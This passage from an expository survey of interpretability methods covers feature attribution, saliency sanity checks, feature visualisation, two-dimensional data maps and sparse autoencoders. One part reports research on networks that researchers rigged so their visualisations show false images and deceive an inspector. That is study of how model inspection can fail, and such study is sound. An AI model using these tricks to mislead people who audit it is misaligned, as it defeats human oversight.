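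None of the rows shows that either feature alone is enough. Suppose a stricter lender approves only applicants with both features, so f = x1 · x2. At (1, 1) the Shapley values and integrated gradients are again (1/2, 1/2), even though the applicant could lose her guarantor and keep the loan only with the first lender. Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the lenders, giving (0, 0) for the first and (1, 1) for the second.

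### What the methods provably share

Lundberg and Lee found a common form behind six methods, including LIME, earlier uses of the Shapley value, and DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues tested on the lending function. Each explanation is a sum

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1z′1 + … + φMz′M

in which every z′ is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent. They then set three conditions: the sum must equal the model's output for the case in question, absent parts must get 0, and a part's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. They conclude that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

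The conclusion needs a fourth condition, that interchangeable features get equal attributions, though Lundberg and Lee call it redundant. Suppose a method always credits income first and gives the guarantor whatever is left. For the lending applicant, it assigns 1 to income and 0 to the guarantor. These attributions add up correctly, and the method gives absent features nothing and never lowers a feature's attribution when its contributions grow. Only the fourth condition rules this method out. That condition is reasonable, but it is a view about how to divide credit fairly and doesn't follow from the model's behaviour.

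Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 methods under one description. Each method simulates the removal of features, and its designers have made three choices:

- How to remove a feature. They can set it to zero, blur part of an image, average over other values, or train a new model without the feature.
- Which behaviour to study. It may be one prediction, the error of one prediction, or the error over a whole dataset.
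- How to summarise the effect. They can remove features singly, take Shapley values, fit an additive model, or search for a small set of features that preserves the output.

The scrambling procedure that Breiman used on the hepatitis records is one of the 26 methods. Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods by combining the choices in new ways.

The lending example shows how much the third choice matters. If we set removed features to zero and study the single decision, taking one feature away from an applicant who has both gives attributions of (0, 0). Adding one feature to an applicant who has neither gives (1, 1), and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2).

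*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) connects removal methods with gradients by describing eight methods as local function approximation. Each method finds the linear function that minimises an average error around the input, and the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use.

| Method | Where g has to fit | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
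| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus random noise | Output |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients | The input plus random noise | Gradient |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor very close to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Copies with parts switched off, weighted by distance | Output |
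| KernelSHAP, the regression form of SHAP | The same copies, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Copies with a single part switched off | Change in output |

(Their definition requires f and g to take the same kind of input. LIME's surrogate takes ones and zeros even when the model takes continuous measurements, and Han and colleagues say that this is not true function approximation. For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, the description therefore fits best when the model's own inputs are binary.)

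They derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the surrogate's class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. The proof takes the input where the explanation does worst and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. For linear surrogates of the lending function, d is 0.25 in absolute error. The surrogate that fits perfectly near (1, 1) predicts approval for everybody, so it is wrong by 1 at (0, 0). If the model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem places no limit on how well an explanation can fit.

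Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model whenever the surrogate could match it exactly. In their test on a linear model of life expectancy, gradients and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. The other methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. A feature with weight 3 and value 2 scores 3 under the first group and 6 under the second, so the two groups can rank even a linear model's features differently.

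### What falls outside each scheme

The next table shows which methods each of the three groups of researchers included.

| Method | Additive form | Removal of features | Local approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | – | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient and integrated gradients | – | – | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | – | – |
| Scrambling a feature across a dataset | – | Yes | – |
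| Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for images | – | – | – |

DeepLIFT doesn't qualify as local approximation because it can give different attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input but are built differently, so its attributions can't be an approximation of the function alone. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP and SmoothGrad don't depend on how the network is built in this way. Whether this dependence matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output might want differently built networks to get different explanations.

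Many interpretability techniques fall outside all three schemes. Some explain a prediction with a sentence written by a second model, or with a similar past case, rather than with a number for each feature. Transparent models such as rule lists need no attributions. Researchers have extended attribution to training examples and to parts of a network, but even this wider form covers only some post-hoc explanations.

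The schemes also assume interpretability, the property that bare claims assert. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", but don't say what makes an approximation interpretable. Han and colleagues take their surrogates from an "interpretable" class of models, but say that they study faithfulness and that it remains unclear what an interpretable explanation is. A linear surrogate with ten thousand non-zero weights fits the additive form as well as one with three. So the proofs establish that the methods perform related calculations, and they would hold even if nobody could understand the results.

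Covert and colleagues link removal to psychology, noting that people often judge a cause by imagining its absence. This makes the calculation familiar, but such reasoning has a long-standing problem with multiple sufficient causes, which arises for the applicant with both features.

Lundberg and Lee ran a small study with people. They told 30 online participants that a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither, then asked them to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided prize money among three men. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the participants already knew the rule, so the study shows how people share out credit in a model they understand, not whether such shares help with an unfamiliar one. When both symptoms are present, the Shapley value of the fever is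 +1. Someone who saw only that number might expect the score to fall once the fever had gone, but it would rise from 2 to 5.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use these tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They rarely compared the methods' numbers, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

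Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures and applied them to six methods. How much the methods agreed depended on the data:

- For a network that predicted the risk category COMPAS assigns to defendants, from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- For a network that sorted news items by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.
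- For photographs divided into large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

The methods' mathematics explains part of this pattern. On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues' later analysis puts the methods in the same two groups, according to whether they multiply by the feature's value. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that either method is wrong, since the two may simply measure different things, as in the lending example. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement tended to be similar or stronger for more complex models, and suggest that the methods may be wrong in different ways on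 those models. Their measures can't show whether methods disagree because they measure different things or because they make different errors.

People who have to act on explanations seldom have a good way to choose between conflicting ones. In a second study, 25 students, researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations. When two explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation that only confirms expectations would never have revealed the asthma effect in the pneumonia model. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% of respondents used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve conflicts,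 is based on 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two measured faithfulness.

Faithfulness tests can't settle which attribution method is best unless one first decides which changes to the input are of interest. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the alteration set features to zero, and gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added a little noise. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms partly because of such problems. They found that when an altered image got a strange score, no test could show whether the attribution method, the model or the unnatural image was at fault.

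### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing on questions such as whether a higher income would help a refused applicant. The proof uses two properties that many people consider strengths of these methods, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

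A case with one feature, income, shows why a complete method may not reveal how changing a feature would affect the output. The reference income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 between these incomes and keeps rising beyond them. In model B, the output also starts at 0, but it climbs to 0.8 midway, falls to 0.5 at the applicant's income and keeps falling. A complete method must give income an attribution of 0.5 in both models, even though a raise would help the applicant in A and harm her in B.

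The general proof works the same way. Choose any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Then bend each model outside that neighbourhood until the attributions match. Anyone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart. Write "sensitivity" for the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour and "specificity" for the worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

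specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, or at least take more than a few values, and some reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to bend in this way, as moderately sized neural networks are. The four-row lending table does not meet the first assumption, but the two lenders with identical Shapley values illustrate the same weakness. Linear models do not meet the second, and their attributions do show how the output will change.

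Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions also fail outside the theorem's worst case, which training might never produce. For the simple family of curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, for a suitable choice of reference. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether attributions could show which direction to move the feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

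Both tasks concern small changes, which favours methods that examine only nearby inputs. The results show that SHAP's division of credit is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody changed a feature, not that the division is wrong. But people do use it as a guide to that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results, which doesn't follow for a flexible model.

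At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0), which is the right answer for someone who wants to know about small changes, though Sundararajan and colleagues would count it as a failure. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always succeeds if the change is small enough, though it too can fail for moderate changes.

They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose an inspector worries that a model reads a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, and suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. That is a lot of computing, but each SHAP estimate in their experiments on tabular data could take 50,000 runs, because it averaged over 500 sets of features and 100 background cases.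 Krishnan's advice to pursue the end directly is sound in such cases.

### Attempts to restore agreement

Another response is to change the model by adding agreement between explanation methods to its training objective, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Developers can then set how much disagreement they will accept. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are valuable. Agreement is a doubtful goal by itself, since two methods can agree and both fail to show an applicant what to change.

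In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) continues the search for a common form, proving that any attribution that is additive, linear and continuous in the model can be written, for each feature, as a weighted average of contributions. In the lending example, the Shapley value averages two contributions, 1 when the other feature is absent and 0 when it is present. Integrated gradients average 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. LIME also fits the form, but standard Grad-CAM doesn't, because setting negative values to zero makes it nonlinear.

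This explains the resemblance between the methods better than a list of examples could. It doesn't help with the applicant's question, because SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to any method with those two properties. Fanale also combines the two approaches in a new method. When it uses Shapley weights, this method credits an interaction among d features with only 1/d of its true size. By that rule, the lending function written as x1 + x2 − x1x2 would get attributions that sum to 1.5, for an output of 1.

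*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different kind of limit, with a proof checked by the program Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. (Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and has nothing to do with sums.) If two features carry almost the same information, training can produce one model that relies mainly on the first and an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature on top for each model, while a stable one must give the same order for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. With the lasso, a training procedure that pushes weights to zero, one of the two features can even get all the credit and the other none.

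A bank that will use one fixed model can give up stability, because it only needs to know what that model does. A scientist needs stability if a second training run on the same records could reverse the order of two suspected risk factors. For cases like the scientist's, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends a method based on an ensemble of models, much as Zhang and colleagues suggested giving experts several equally good additive models. However, the resulting ranking no longer describes any single model faithfully.

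## Heat maps, synthesised images and two-dimensional maps

Lipton objected to treating appealing pictures as proof of interpretability. He also wrote in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people discuss the form and appeal of such pictures but lack "a rigorous standard of correctness". A picture can look right for reasons unrelated to the model, and researchers have since built tests to detect when this happens.

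### Heat maps and the scrambled network

A heat map colours each pixel of an image according to its attribution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce very similar pictures. The edge detector uses no network, so its output can't explain a network's prediction, however convincing it looks. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map highlights the bird, that alone doesn't show that the network has learned what birds look like.

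Based on this observation, they proposed a test that replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers and redraws the heat map. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't have depended on what it learned. They ran the test on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, randomising its weights in 17 stages from the output layer down to the input.

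In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which they could do only by memorising them. On new images the networks did no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

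| Method | How it differs from a plain gradient | Map after scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so the map is coarser | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Hardly changes |
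| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply by the pixel values, or by their difference from a reference | Outline stays, signs change |

The last row shows why looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. The outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling. But an attribution also has a sign, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against the label. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

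The outline remains visible because gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so the result there is 0 whatever the network computes. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradient is random.

### Objections to the scrambling test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some methods failed the sanity checks because of the images used. A picture of a single digit contains only one thing to highlight. If a random network also responds to the digit, a correct map of that network will resemble a correct map of the trained one, so the similarity can't be used to judge the method.

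Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed. Their evidence is largely example maps that readers judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against. But Yona and Greenfeld knew which object the trained network had to use, so they could check the maps against it.

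Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different fault in the test, which often measures change with a standard image-similarity score. They proved that uncorrelated random noise brings this score close to its minimum, so a method that produced only such noise would do very well on the test. Gradients in these networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that scrambling also makes the network's function less smooth, which would add more noise.

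Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same. Scrambling starts at the top, so the lower layers are intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and the lake should stay dark in the map. This explains some similarity in the early stages, but not why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled every layer.

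However, guided backpropagation did well on another test. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, so the two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should select or reject a method by the scrambling test alone. Neither they nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute the test's underlying principle that an explanation of a model must depend on the model.

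Researchers now mostly use the test in this limited way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it with a refinement that averages the result over noisy copies of each image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" because of the shortcomings Binder and colleagues found. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

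*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still includes the test because a map can do well on other measures while depending very little on the network. It also explains that no measure is final because there is no correct map to compare against. People can draw a box around the bird in a photograph, but not around the evidence the network used. If a network recognises birds by the branches around them, a faithful map highlights the branches and scores poorly on a test of whether it highlights the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that human judges also wrongly penalise such maps.

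Practice in applied work has changed less. For example, according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), papers on programs that detect AI-generated images typically print only a few maps as illustration, so readers can't tell an informative map from one that merely favours the same part of every image, such as the centre.

### The watermark experiment

In a well-known success story for heat maps, a network had been trained to distinguish horses from cars, and its heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark turned out to be more common in one of the two classes, and many people concluded that the maps had revealed what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of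 the cats, others on images with the watermark on half of each, and others on images without it.

The first group learned to use the watermark. These networks ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time on images like those they had trained on, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The heat maps barely reflected this. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever images the network had trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's importance, while whether it had been a useful clue in training or a distraction equally common on both animals explained 2% or 3%.

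Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness code in the same photographs, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures and the task were unchanged, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three groups of networks. One might expect this from a method that multiplies by pixel values.

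They infer that the maps are largely independent of the model, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. They discarded the signs of the attributions, which depended most clearly on the network in the 2018 tests of integrated gradients. They also left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the methods that had passed the 2018 tests. The networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when it appeared, so it did affect them, and a faithful map could give it some weight.

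The experiment shows that a bright watermark is no evidence that a network learned to use it as a clue. The drop from 92% to 79% was much better evidence, and finding it required only a second set of test images.

### Images made to excite one unit

A heat map explains the response to an existing photograph. To find out what a single unit inside a network responds to, researchers can generate a new image instead, a technique known as feature visualisation:

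1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate how the unit's activity would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Adjust the pixels in the direction that increases the activity.
4. Repeat, usually with extra terms that favour natural-looking images.

The synthesised image approximates the input that activates the unit most. In an early example that Lipton describes, strengthening certain units made dog faces appear all over a picture, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals. A viewer could easily call such a unit a dog detector and assume that it also detects dogs in ordinary photographs.

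In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks for which this assumption is false. They started with a unit that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. The two are easy to tell apart because a synthesised image starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. A new unit passes on the feather signal if the input is a photograph and the doughnut signal if it is not. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces an image of a doughnut.

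They could do this for a whole layer at once, and could even make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Altering all the visualisations in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another version needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that activate only at those higher levels. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change. An inspector who relied on such pictures to examine a company's network could therefore be deceived, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone would make the effort.

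They also examined an ordinary, untampered network. If a synthesised "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They scored this similarity on a scale where 1 meant as alike as two photographs from the same class and 0 meant as alike as photographs from different classes. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthesised cat were about as similar to those for a real cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The score rose only in the last third.

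Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to simple textures, but harder to excuse in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. The test covered only last-layer units, chosen because each one stands for a known class, so it does not directly measure the hidden units that people most want to understand.

A mathematical limit applies to any method of this kind. The image that excites a unit most is the location of a function's maximum, and a maximum reveals little about the rest of the function. For example, take two lenders who score applicants on income and a guarantor, each from 0 to 1:

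f = 0.9x1 + 0.1x2
g = 0.1x1 + 0.9x2

Both lenders give their highest score, 1, to an applicant with a high income and a guarantor, and their lowest, 0, to an applicant with neither. Someone who knows only these two extremes can't tell the lenders apart, but the first lender gives an applicant with a high income and no guarantor 0.9, while the second gives the same applicant 0.1.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, even with the images that excite a unit most and least, no rule for predicting its response to other images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest responses. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only increase as each input increases. It doesn't hold for a linear function of one input, but most people could understand such a function without a picture.

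These guarantees are about the worst case, and a trained network may do better. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the pictures are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend always combining the pictures with other evidence, such as real images that activate the same unit.

Those real images may be enough by themselves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues in which synthesised images gave people no better insight into what activates a network than examples from the data did. It adds that many synthesised images make no sense to people at all. In principle a synthesised image has an advantage, since a photograph of a dog also contains grass and a lead, and the viewer can't tell which of them excited the unit. The experiments suggest that this advantage doesn't help people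 much in practice. (Photographs are not a perfectly safe alternative, because Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that someone can manipulate those explanations too.)

### Two-dimensional maps of data

Neural networks represent each input as a long list of numbers. To see which inputs a network treats as similar, researchers often shrink each list to a point on a flat map, so that a thousand images become a thousand dots. The two most popular methods are t-SNE and UMAP:

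- t-SNE calculates how similar each pair of points is in the original data. It then moves the dots around the page until their similarities match the original ones as closely as possible, as *Bioinformatic Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Proteome Alternations During Infections* describes.
- UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots to reproduce this network of links. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* notes that it is faster than t-SNE and arguably preserves more of the large-scale structure.

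Both methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together. Viewers are tempted to read much more into the resulting map, for example that two distant clusters are very different, that a wide cluster is very varied, or that a line of points between two clusters is a path from one to the other.

Most of the careful testing comes from biology, where each dot is a cell and the list records the activity of thousands of genes. These maps show data rather than a network's internal representations, but the geometrical problem is the same for both. Suppose four cells each have one active gene, a different one in each cell. Any two cells then differ in two genes, so all four are equally far apart. At most three points can be equally far apart on a flat page, so every map of these cells must make some pairs look more alike than others.

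Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much reducing data to two dimensions distorts it. They calculated that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions, though this comes from a theorem about arbitrary data and a particular dataset may need fewer. On real data, they compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The average mismatch corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30. They also picked out groups whose cells were all very close together and groups whose cells were all far apart, and the two kinds looked equally scattered on the map.

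Such distortions can reverse a scientific conclusion. Chari and Pachter used two competing programs to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP pictures one seemed to mix them thoroughly and the other to keep them apart. In a study of mouse embryos, whether groups of cells seemed to exist under only one condition depended on how many neighbours the user told the mapping program to consider.

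People also use these maps to check that a clustering program has found real groups. But common software builds both the clusters and the map from the same list of neighbours, so the two are likely to agree even if the list is misleading.

To show how arbitrary the shapes are, Chari and Pachter wrote Picasso, a program that forces cells into any outline the user chooses, including an elephant. They scored maps on how well they preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on spread.

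Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but rejected the conclusion. Both of Chari and Pachter's scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Biologists often want to know which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues measured how well the maps show this as well. They also scored principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that projects the data onto the two directions in which they vary most.

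| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and PCA |
|---|---|---|
| How often neighbours on the map are of the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data that stay its neighbours on the map | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

As Chari and Pachter say, most exact neighbours are lost (second row), but the cells that replace them are nearly always of the same type (first row). To address the possible objection that the cell types came from clustering programs, which would favour maps that show clusters, Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose types they knew and got the same result.

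This is a good answer to the elephant argument, but it doesn't address most of the other evidence, as Lause and colleagues acknowledge by limiting their reply to that argument. They agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. The remaining dispute is about using the maps for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, such as that two groups of cells are distinct, which a biologist should then check in the full data. Chari and Pachter had already argued that a user who can't tell which patterns are real ends up exploring the quirks of the method and the data at the same time, and will tend to see what they expected.

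Which advice is better depends on the pattern in the map. The measurements by Lause and colleagues give a biologist some reason to take separate clusters seriously. They don't support reading meaning into the width of a gap between clusters or a bridge connecting them, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters and non-existent trajectories among the known faults of these methods. Neither side tested whether exploring with the maps leads biologists to more discoveries or only to more false leads.

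### Different standards for different pictures

These techniques have less in common than their appearance suggests. A heat map is a list of attributions, and it would be just as faithful printed as a column of numbers. A t-SNE map is a list of coordinates. Calling the techniques "visualisations" therefore groups them by how people receive the results, although the results describe different things and have to meet different standards.

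| Picture | What it is about | What it has to get right | A convincing picture that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | One prediction | The bright pixels are the ones that this prediction depends on | The output of an edge detector |
| Synthesised image | One unit | The unit responds to the same pattern in real images | The doughnut from a unit that detects feathers |
| Two-dimensional map | A set of data | Dots that are close together stand for similar cases | The elephant |

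A standard for one kind of picture can't be used for another. Scrambling a model's trained weights can test a heat map, but a map of gene activity has no such weights. Nor can a heat map be judged by how well it preserves neighbours, because it has none to preserve. People may also need different things from the same kind of picture. A biologist sorting cells into types can accept a map that loses most exact neighbours, while one tracing how a cell develops may not be able to.

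The last column points to a test that works for all of them, which is to produce a comparison picture without the property and check whether the real one can be told apart from it. Researchers who study internal features use random baselines for the same purpose. But any scientific instrument can be checked this way, so the test doesn't supply the common property that Lipton found missing. The check also has to measure the right thing, since the elephant matched UMAP on distances but did far worse on cell types.

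## Internal features found by sparse autoencoders

In recent years the most prominent claims of interpretability have been about parts of language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes such a claim in its title. These features are units that a second, simpler network finds in the language model's activity. "Internal features" is a clearer name for them, because "features" can also mean measured inputs such as income.

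### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its layers turn each token into long lists of numbers. People could read the network directly if each neuron stood for one thing, but two teams reported in 2023 that their networks seemed far from this. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that a rater at the AI company Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small model 0 points out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The most famous unreadable neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

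The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a pattern of activity across several neurons). This works if only a few concepts are active at once. For example, a network with two neurons might represent loans as (1, 0), rivers as (0, 1) and cats as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is then active for both loans and cats, so someone watching only that neuron could not reliably tell which concept was present.

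### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activity alone. Let x be the list of numbers in one layer for one token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a much longer list z, in which each number is the activity of one internal feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction for each internal feature, multiplied by that feature's activity. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

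L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zj|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most internal features at zero, and λ sets its weight. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. In their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues converted each list of 2,304 numbers from Google's Gemma 2 model into a list of 73,728 internal features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

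In the two-neuron example, suppose the activity is (1, 1). With the three directions above, the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from one unit each of "loan" and "river", with a penalty of 2λ, or from 1.41 units of "cat", with a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is lower with "cat", which is the right concept if the text was about a cat but the wrong one if it was about a loan for a house by a river. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a low loss is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses.

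### Scoring a label

Internal features have no names. People can label a feature by reading the snippets of text that activate it most strongly, but nobody can do this for 73,728 features, so researchers usually ask a language model to write the labels. They then give a language model only the label and some new snippets, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. In most of this literature, a feature is "interpretable" if the predictions made from a short label are mostly right.

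Here is an invented feature that a language model has labelled "borrowing money":

| Snippet | Activity | Predicted from the label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank approved her loan on Monday. | 8.1 | Active | Yes |
| He repaid the loan two years early. | 7.4 | Active | Yes |
| A student loan can take decades to clear. | 6.9 | Active | Yes |
| The striker joined Leeds on loan. | 5.2 | Inactive | No |
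| Loan sharks charge ruinous interest. | 3.0 | Active | Yes |
| She took out a mortgage on the flat. | 0 | Active | No |
| The river froze in January. | 0 | Inactive | Yes |
| Add two eggs and stir. | 0 | Inactive | Yes |
| The museum opens at nine. | 0 | Inactive | Yes |
| His flight left from Gate 12. | 0 | Inactive | Yes |

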